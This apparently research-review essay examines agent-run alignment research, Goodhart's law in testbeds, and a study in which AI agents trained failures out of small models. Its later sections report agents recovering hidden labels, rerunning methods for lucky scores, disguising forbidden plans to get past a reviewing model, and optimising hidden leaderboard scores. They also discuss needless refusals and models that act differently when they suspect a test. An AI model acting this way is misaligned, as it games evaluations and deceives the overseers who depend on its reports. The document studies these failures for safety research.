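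The 0.93 method depends most on truth being the salient feature. It favours training examples on which the feature found by contrast-consistent search (CCS) agrees with the supervisor's label. If that feature is the quality of the reply, this removes many wrong labels, but CCS may find a different feature. When Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from all but one method followed toxicity about as closely as they followed sexual explicitness, or more closely.

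Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and CCS finds a feature unrelated to which reply is better, such as length in a dataset where longer replies are no better. The feature will agree with the supervisor on about half the examples. Using the weights from the earlier worked example, each agreeing example counts 0.9 and each disagreeing one 0.07. The agreeing examples then make up

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.07) ≈ 93%

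of the new training set. The irrelevant feature now predicts 93% of the training labels, while the correct answer still predicts only 70%. The easiest way for the student to fit these labels is to judge by length, and a method meant to remove the supervisor's mistakes will have taught the student a new one.

The later steps would not fix this. The evolution strategy cannot distinguish a preference for longer replies from a preference for better ones. Combining 16 models helps if their mistakes differ, but all 16 would probably have learned the same salient feature.

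EM posterior has a similar weakness. If the strong model's predictions before training depended on length, the method would treat the supervisor's correct labels as errors whenever they conflicted with those predictions.

The condition that labels be equally common is easy to meet when the method compares replies, because showing each pair in both orders makes "the first reply is better" true exactly half the time, whatever the data. It is harder to meet when the method judges single items, such as whether a piece of code is malicious.

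Overlap density, which scored 0.75, selects half the training examples and balances the two labels among them. If 10 of 1,000 pieces of code are malicious and the supervisor is right on 90% of each kind, it will label 108 pieces malicious, 99 of them wrongly. If the method then selects equal numbers with each label, half the student's training examples will be labeled malicious, and about 92% of those labels will be wrong unless the other selection criteria remove the false alarms. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier's rough labels to rebalance the data, but warn that this could fail if truth isn't salient or if some questions have no answer. Their mixed results for CCS on mathematics suggest that imbalance doesn't always do harm.

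If two replies are equally good, or the question is too hard for the model, the student should give a probability of 50%, but the evolution strategy assigns that a fitness of 0. The refinement therefore pushes the student towards confident predictions on questions where it should be uncertain. This problem would not show up in PGR on a testbed where one of the two answers is always correct.

The questions in Canavan and colleagues' datasets also have two possible answers each, so even good results on them would not show whether the methods work with more. EM posterior describes the supervisor's reliability on a question with two rates, one for each possible right answer. With k possible answers it would need k(k − 1) rates, which is 12 for four answers and 90 for ten. Essays and research plans have no list of possible answers. One could still compare written work two pieces at a time, as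 developers do when training chatbots, but a comparison only shows which piece is better, and both could be unsafe.

The MDL curriculum, the simplest of the published methods, has the fewest such conditions because it relies only on the supervisor's labels and confidence. It needs the supervisor to be more accurate when confident, which may not be true of people judging work they don't understand. On data where length or political leaning is more salient than quality, it could plausibly beat the method that scored 0.93, but an agent that selects methods by PGR on the chat testbed would have no reason to prefer it.

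### Tests by other researchers

Wen and colleagues released their testbed, with its datasets and baselines, so other researchers can repeat the work. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent test of the agents' methods on other models or data. Testing even the 0.93 method, which uses 16 models and an evolution strategy, would take only a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original search.

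The closest evidence concerns methods that people designed. Le and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen3 models to judge replies using weak labels, then tested them on preferences from other datasets. On both familiar and unfamiliar data, the ANCHOR method came closest to the performance of a model trained on the target dataset. Much of its remaining shortfall on unfamiliar data also affected models trained on correct labels. So a method can reduce the damage from weak labels on more than one dataset, but this is weak evidence that methods found through hundreds of hours of optimisation on one dataset would do the same.

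EleutherAI's earlier results are less encouraging. Its supervisor was the same size as the April testbed's and came from the same Qwen1.5 series. Ordinary weak-to-strong training worked consistently across 21 datasets. Apart from the confidence loss, attempts to improve on it mostly failed, including those that used probes or made other changes to the training target. The probe methods differed from the agents', so these results don't show that CCS with an evolution strategy would fail too. Running the agents' five published methods on the same 21 datasets would show how many beat ordinary training on data they weren't selected for.

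## When does optimising an imperfect testbed yield methods that fail elsewhere?

A method's score on a testbed has two parts:

S = V + D

A method's score S is made up of V, its value on the real problem, and D, the part specific to the testbed. Nobody can observe V for superhuman supervision, but another task can stand in for the real problem to illustrate the split. The agents' best method from April 2026 beat the human baseline on chat, and it kept most of that lead on mathematics and about a third of it on code. The chat lead would therefore be mostly V if mathematics were the real problem, but about two thirds D if code were.

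If the gap between testbed score and performance elsewhere is the same for every method, the scores may be too high or too low, but the ranking is right. If the gap varies, a search for high scores favours methods whose scores are inflated as well as methods that perform well elsewhere.

D can vary for two reasons. One is luck, such as a fortunate random seed or a set of test questions that happens to suit the method. The other is systematic, because a method may rely on some feature of the testbed that the real problem lacks. Retesting with new seeds and new questions of the same kind reveals the effect of luck but not the systematic effect.

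### How much of the gain is real?

Suppose V and D are independent and normally distributed across methods, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that an average method has a value of 0. The expected results for the method with the highest score are then:

| Methods tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best method in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

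Half the winner's score does not reflect true value, and the search misses the best method in the pool. But the longer search still finds a method with twice the true value of the one the shorter search finds. Searching longer is therefore worthwhile if the goal is only a better method, but anyone who treats the score of 4.6 as a measure of safety will be badly overconfident.

The half comes from the equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal V and D, in which V's share of the gain is

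Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D))

If D's variance is 4 instead of 1, V's share of the variance in scores falls to a fifth. The best of 1,000 methods then has an expected score of 7.2, higher than on the better testbed, and an expected true value of 1.4.

This model treats a search as picking from a fixed pool of methods. But agents also build new methods from earlier winners, so a trick with high D can end up in most of the methods they try later.

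### When one error outweighs everything else

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, because the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is still normal, but the chance that D exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among ten methods, the largest D is typically about 4, and V still has some influence on which method wins. Among 1,000, the largest D is typically about 38 and the second largest about 24, while nearly every V lies between −3 and 3. The method with the largest D will then usually win whatever its V, so the winner is hardly better than a method picked at random. The winner's true value therefore rises early in the search and falls back later.

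Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and D are independent and D has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the expected V of methods that score above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If instead D's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without bound. They named the first outcome after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

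Performance gap recovered (PGR) can have heavy-tailed errors because it divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling's. When that gap is tiny, a small chance gain in accuracy produces a very large score. An agent maximising average PGR over many datasets, a few of them with tiny gaps, would mostly be selecting for these chance gains.

The April testbed had a wide gap, which limits how high PGR can go. But if just one method in 1,000 uses an exploit to recover the hidden labels and scores close to the maximum, it will come first, and readers can't infer its V from its score.

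Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The scores of one were approximately normal on 16,000 replies from a chat model. An automated search for text with extreme scores found no score large enough to cause the catastrophic outcome. This suggests that the errors of such reward models are light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse cases. The results are weak evidence about D across research methods, because an agent can write any program.

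### When higher scores go with worse methods

If V and D are correlated, more search can do harm even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive V's share of a very high score when both are normal:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of V, b is the variance of D, and c is their covariance, which is negative if methods with high V tend to have low D. When a and b are both 1, the share is one half for any c, but a negative c brings the scores closer together, so selecting the highest-scoring method gains less. With c = −0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 methods has an expected score of 3.2 and an expected true value of 1.6, compared with 4.6 and 2.3 when c = 0.

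The share becomes negative if c is below −a, which can only happen if D varies more than V. Majka and El-Mhamdi concentrate on the opposite case, but the same arithmetic applies. Let V have variance 1, D variance 4, and c be −1.5:

(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25

The best of ten methods now has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected true value of −0.5. For the best of 1,000, these are 4.6 and −1.1, so the longer search finds a worse method. The scores are the same as in the first example, because S has a variance of 2 in both, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the search was finding better or worse methods.

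Weak-to-strong research could plausibly produce a negative correlation. Every method involves a choice about how much to trust the strong model when it disagrees with its supervisor. On a testbed where the strong model's initial judgments are mostly right, more trust raises the score. But if a superhuman AI's initial judgments tracked something other than the truth, such as what people like to hear, more trust would lower V. It is unknown whether this effect is strong enough to make V's share negative.

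Selecting for high scores can fail even when V and D are uncorrelated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, D averages zero at every level of V. It has a variance of 4 for mediocre methods, those with V between −1 and 1, and is always zero for the rest. Among 1,000 methods, the best mediocre one would score above 6 and the best of the others about 3. A mediocre method therefore nearly always wins, and its V cannot exceed 1 however long the search goes on. This could happen if scores were accurate for careful methods but erratic for careless ones.

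*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which D is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when V is small, so V falls to its minimum as the score rises.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

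*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. Each has a counterpart in weak-to-strong research.

The case of independent noise in the first example is regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as when an agent trains one method with many seeds and keeps the highest-scoring run. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount each score. Suppose method A scores 4 on a test whose errors have variance 3, and method B scores 3 on one whose errors have variance 0.5. If the true value V has mean 0 and variance 1, its expected value is 4 × 1/4 = 1 for A and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for B, so B is the better choice.

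In extremal Goodhart, very high scores arise under conditions unlike those in which people checked the measure. A PGR of 0.2 or 0.5 is a reasonable sign of how well a student copes with bad labels. To score above 1, a student needs some advantage the ceiling lacked, such as combining the answers of 16 models, which may have nothing to do with bad labels. *Embedded Agency* notes that such changes in what a score reflects can come with little or no warning.

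Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure or its causes in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, if an ordinary student gives the same verdict when two replies swap places, that may be a fair sign of accuracy. It is a worse sign under the agents' 0.93 method, because that method trains students directly for this consistency.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different goal. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Anthropic's researchers wanted better training methods, but the agents' task was to raise PGR, and some agents recovered hidden labels. This can happen when an agent's incentive differs from what its employer wants, even if the agent has no secret plan.

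### Overoptimisation in reward models

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they built a proxy testbed in which a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure the true reward.

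One of their optimisation methods was best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n replies and the small reward model picks one. As n grew, the true reward rose and then fell:

true reward = d(α − βd)

α is the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly the errors catch up. The distance d measures how far the optimisation has moved from the original chatbot. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more labels made the fall less severe.

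Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because true value always rises with the score under such errors. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may be better among the replies a reward model was trained on, but stop being better beyond a certain length. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that high errors tend to come with low value.

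*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove it.

A 2026 result concerns the height of the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

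true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit, and more comparisons raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by less than 40%.

The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the human role. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97–99% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest models, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

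If testbeds have a similar limit, the agents' search raises K without changing M. An agent learns more about the testbed's score from each submission, but nothing new about how that score relates to superhuman supervision. Gao and colleagues' experiments are also an imperfect analogy, because the "true" reward is another model's score. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

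### What changes when agents do the searching?

Agents try more methods than human researchers do. The two researchers tuned four in April, while Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 scored methods in a single search. If V and D are independent and normal, the best of four methods has an expected true value of 0.7 and an expected illusory gain of the same size. For the best of 150, both are about 1.9, so the agents find a much better method, but the overestimate grows by the same amount.

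People also tend to have an opinion on whether a trick is in the spirit of the problem, and this informal judgement can help a lot. Suppose a researcher's hunch about each method is as accurate as the testbed score, and their errors are independent. Choosing the method with the highest average of hunch and score from about 240 would then give a true value of 2.3, the same as choosing from 1,000 by score alone. In the example where V's share was negative, only the hunch would favour better methods.

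Agents can make such judgements too. Chen and colleagues had another AI check for a list of forbidden shortcuts, but such a list covers only the ones somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes that people would not, and such mistakes are harder for reviewers to spot. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

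Sharing findings has a similar double effect, because it can spread a testbed's quirks as well as real improvements. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents in parallel on 30 machine learning competitions. After 72 hours, agents that built on one another's solutions outranked 76% of the human entries on average, compared with 65% for agents that started afresh. The ranks came from test data that the agents never saw, so the improvements that spread were real. Quirks would spread just as efficiently, because an agent can post a method's PGR to the forum but not its V. Bowkis and colleagues add that copies of one model are likely to make correlated errors. Agreement among nine copies of Claude that a method is sound is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent research groups.

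### Do human researchers overfit less?

Human researchers have optimised against fixed benchmarks for decades, with less damage than one might expect. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably, but methods that had improved on the old test sets mostly improved on the new ones too, so the ranking largely held, as happens when D is roughly constant. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred online competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

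The evidence is less reassuring for tuning settings. In a large reanalysis, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that tuning often led to overfitting, which was usually mild but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse than the defaults.

Agents have done about as well as people under similar conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks and showed them only their scores on a validation set. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds per task, and their results on hidden data improved along with their validation scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had similar results when a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data. When agents reported their own scores, performance stopped improving after a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to noisy evaluation, in which lucky data splits and bugs produce false successes,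 rather than to agents memorising the data.

Bertran and colleagues think successful methods avoid overfitting because they are simple. They had one agent summarise a method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), then asked a fresh agent to rebuild it from the summary without seeing the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt method performed nearly as well as the original or better. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

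A second experiment told the agents only whether each submission beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, which is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on 5,000 validation examples is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. The agents did as well with this feedback as with full scores.

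The same agents overfitted badly when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Access and instructions therefore seem to matter more than whether the researcher is a person or an AI. But nobody appears to have given people and agents the same testbed, number of scored attempts and independent test, so the comparison is indirect.

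Most of this evidence concerns the part of D that comes from luck. The hidden data came from the same source as the validation data, so a method that exploited a regularity in that source would do well on both. A systematic trick such as "choose the most common answer" can also be stated in a few tokens, and a fresh agent could easily reproduce it. The results are therefore reassuring about lucky scores but provide little evidence about disanalogies.

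*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) comes closer to testing the systematic part. It had agents build models for monitoring machine condition and compared them on a benchmark meant to resemble practical use. The agents fitted whatever was in their data, including traces of how it was collected, and their own checks could not reveal problems that the data did not show. The paper attributes the same failings to human researchers in the field.

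### Why more search does not fix a blind spot

Suppose the testbed can't detect scheming, and half of all methods include a safeguard that would stop a scheming AI from deceiving its supervisors. Because the safeguard doesn't affect the score, the highest-scoring method will include it half the time, whether the agents try ten methods or ten million.

Many safeguards would lower the score, for example because they discard suspicious training data that is in fact useful. If a safeguard lowers the score by 1 in the example with independent normal V and D, the highest-scoring of ten methods includes it about 25% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 only about 8% of the time. Searching for higher scores therefore tends to remove the safeguard, even if no agent intends to remove it.

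Later experiments may not reveal the loss either. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the first visible failure could come after developers have released a misaligned AI, and until then a method without the safeguard would look like an improvement.

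## Do several benchmarks and hidden tests make the gains carry over?

The April agents improved their methods on one task with one pair of models, but the methods worked unevenly elsewhere. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study with a more careful testbed. It used several benchmarks for each problem, a score that required progress on all of them, a check for side effects, and tests that the agents never saw. Its agents' methods carried over to new questions, conversations and models much more consistently.

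The problems also differed in that they were known faults in small models, which public benchmarks already measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because progress on them is measurable, unlike progress on scalable oversight.

### Ten failures and a demanding score

The study covers ten alignment failures. For each failure, the team picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that clearly showed it, and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a way to train the failure out of the model. The agents were not allowed to use training answers that they or any larger model had written. Otherwise they could have trained the small model to copy Claude, which wouldn't help if the model that needed fixing were the most capable one available.

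Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the agents' result was the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect score:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

If the model scored 60% before training and 80% after, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. This resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but PGR measures the gap to another trained model, so a poorly trained ceiling model can inflate it. The team also left out benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored 90% or more, which avoids the small gaps that make PGR unstable.

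The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so it scores lower than a method that closes half the gap on all three. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

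The table shows the best score that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported for each failure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study. The team later tried the agents' method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
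| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
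| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 2× |

The method for deception, for example, records the small model's answer to a plainly worded question, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt adds pressure, such as an offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict everything, so the agent added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. It trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one.

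### What the side-effect checks let through

Training a fault out of a model can make it worse at other things, so the team tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following (for example, keeping to a requested format). A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for its result on any of these tests lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

With only 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were wide, and a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before failing. Quadrupling the number of questions would roughly halve that margin. Instruction following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and mathematics fell by 10 points under the method for reward hacking. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance alone would make all ten instruction-following results fall only about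 once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

Another side effect is refusing too much, which is an easy way for a model to look safe. In two further experiments, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The team rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Every method that scored between them failed the same check. Without this check, the agents would have more than doubled their score with a less useful model.

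The accepted winner also came close to failing the check for needless refusals. Its rating was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and the lower end of its confidence interval was exactly at the limit. When agents search for the highest score that passes a check, the winner will often be a method that barely passes.

These two experiments did ease the worry that fixing one fault would cause another. About a third of the methods tried on the smaller model, and well over half of those tried on the larger one, improved all ten behaviours.

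### Hidden benchmarks and audits

In the main experiments, each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which had to test the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks on different material. The material could differ in scenario, subject or format. For deception, all the benchmarks concern lying under pressure, so the hidden one deliberately excludes lying on request, which is a different mechanism. For some failures, the team found no separate benchmark, so it split an existing one and hid a part with different scenarios. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, uses unseen games from the same collection of text adventures that the agents were scored on.

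The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the team then applied whichever leading method had the best hidden score to a larger model, and the gain held up again. Six of the ten larger models were at most about twice the size of the original, but four of the ten came from a different developer, which is a useful test in itself.

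Choosing by hidden-test score makes the test less independent, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by choosing only among the leaders, and they used a separate test that had played no part in selection for the final evaluation.

That test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model, the auditor, receives a description of the failure, invents a situation that might provoke it, and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The agents' methods made both the original and the larger models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation.

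The audits also show how well the benchmark score predicts behaviour elsewhere. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, using three-turn conversations. Lower ratings are better:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
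| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The two winners had closed similar shares of the gap on their benchmarks, 82% and 79%. In the audits, the prompt-injection winner covered 86% of the distance to a perfect rating, and the deception winner only 28%. Part of this difference may come from the audit's scoring, which rates each conversation by its worst moment. Even so, a high score on several benchmarks was a poor guide to how much the audit ratings improved.

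For both failures, moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all the benefit, and moving from there to the top added little or none. Perhaps the benchmarks stopped being informative once a method did fairly well on them. Chen and colleagues suggest two other explanations: such small models may not be able to become much safer in half an hour of training, or improvement may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The audits showed no clear sign of the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in reward models.

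A side experiment casts more doubt on the benchmark's ranking of the top methods. The team repeated two searches but let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method tied the best ordinary one on the benchmark (41%) but was far safer in the audits. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher, 34% against 23%, but did worse in the audits and was barely better than the untrained model. An agent choosing by benchmark score would therefore have picked the worse method for sycophancy.

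### Hill-climbing on one benchmark

The August study differs from the April one in its problems, its agents and its testbed, so comparing their results can't isolate the testbed's effect. An ablation, which removes one part of a design to see what it contributes, provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with one benchmark instead of three, then tested the winning method on the other two.

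| Benchmark | Role | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | The only one scored | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Not used in the search | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Not used in the search | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | The hidden benchmark in the main experiment | 69.4% |

The ordinary average over the first three benchmarks is 20%, but the geometric mean is zero because the method made the model worse on one of them. The team that had to improve on all three reached 79%.

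In the last row, which comes from a chart in the study's first version, the method did almost as well on the hidden benchmark as on the one the agents had optimised for. If the team had used only these two benchmarks, the method would have appeared to generalise. They may simply have more in common with each other than with Tensor Trust, whose attacks come from an online game. So a hidden test can miss overfitting if it shares the feature that a method exploits, as the second test sets for mathematics and code did in April.

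The researchers repeated the ablation for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark, depending on the team. On three measures that a team had not optimised for, its winning method changed the average result by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the three measures in that average is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, as Chen and colleagues explain in a caption. A method could therefore resist more attacks, refuse more harmless requests and show no change on average. But two of the three measures fell for every team, so each winner must have become worse at resisting at least one kind of attack it had not trained for.

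These results strongly suggest that using several benchmarks helped. They don't show how many are enough, because the ablation compares a single benchmark with a full set and tests no number in between. Chen and colleagues advise using as many as possible, since it is hard to tell in advance which benchmark will lead to methods that generalise.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

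The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The team then implemented it, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

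Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several searches, while the second averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea by only 20%, so that idea closed about 68% of the gap. At their core, both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

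The scoring was hard on people who had only one attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea scores zero if any benchmark doesn't improve, or if performance in mathematics or instruction following drops. An agent that received a zero could look at the results for each benchmark, find the problem and try again. Giving the researchers the same feedback and several attempts would be fairer, but it would soon become expensive.

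The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of easily obtained feedback than of who has better ideas, especially since the agents mostly refined familiar methods.

### A slightly weaker model improves a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model corrected much weaker ones, but developers may eventually need existing models to help align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues took a small step in that direction by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single-number summary of general ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

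Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. The score came from a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The team rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, increased needless refusals, or made the model show more signs of noticing it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit result, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

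Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for far more than the ten failures measured here. Petri served as an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, and Chen and colleagues report no separate hidden test for it.

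The experiment resembles superhuman supervision in that a weaker model directed the training of a stronger one. But the resemblance is limited, because the two models differed by two points, so Sonnet 5 could probably understand nearly everything Opus 4.8 did. People may not understand much of what a superhuman AI does.

More importantly, Sonnet 5 did not have to judge the stronger model's work, because the audit did that after every attempt. In a weak-to-strong experiment, this would be like letting the supervisor grade each trained student against the answer key before deciding what to try next. Nobody will have that key for superhuman work. The result does show that a model can find useful training data for a somewhat stronger one if something else reliably measures the outcome.

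Whether an audit could do this for a superhuman AI depends on the type of fault. A judge can recognise flattery or compliance with a harmful request by reading the conversation, but it may miss a subtle flaw in a million lines of code. A model might also behave well because it suspects a test. The team checks for this by looking for signs in what the model writes, so the check would miss a model that noticed the test but wrote nothing to show it.

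In a closer analogue, Sonnet 5 would itself rate the stronger model's behaviour during the search, on tasks where Sonnet 5 often makes mistakes. A trusted audit would grade only the final result. This would be a form of sandwiching, with a weaker model in the role of the non-experts. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the result depended on reliable outside judgement.

### Keeping a hidden test hidden

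A monitoring system checked the records of all 1,601 methods in the study, including the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). Some agents reran unchanged methods in the hope of a lucky score, some built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became one of the study's reported methods.

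The design left fewer ways to cheat than the April testbed did. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program scored it, so they could not recover hidden labels by varying their predictions. The hidden data was stored under a user account that the agents' programs had no permission to read.

The 39 cases are a minimum, because the monitor relies heavily on agents revealing their intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

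Hiding the test questions is not enough if agents can see the scores. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents submitted work and a leaderboard showed how each submission scored on held-out data. In one run, an agent stopped using the public measure and optimised the held-out score directly. Another decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies in a row, because only its best result would count. The researcher in charge at first reported that the run had gone well.

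Chen and colleagues' agents never received their hidden scores, so they could not do this. But people can also make a hidden test less reliable by reusing it. If a team sees that a method fails, changes the testbed and reruns the search until the hidden result looks good, the test gradually becomes part of the search.

### Beyond the reach of these safeguards

Agents cannot reduce a score for a failure that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures are too rare to show up in an audit. Each audit in the week-long experiments consisted of 548 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 such conversations would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in an audit, and the agents could hardly tell whether a method had made it more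 or less common.

Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures a new AI is likely to have, based on how earlier versions turned out. They also suggest automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. Both could shorten the time between discovering a failure and measuring it, but the forecasts would be least reliable for an AI unlike its predecessors.

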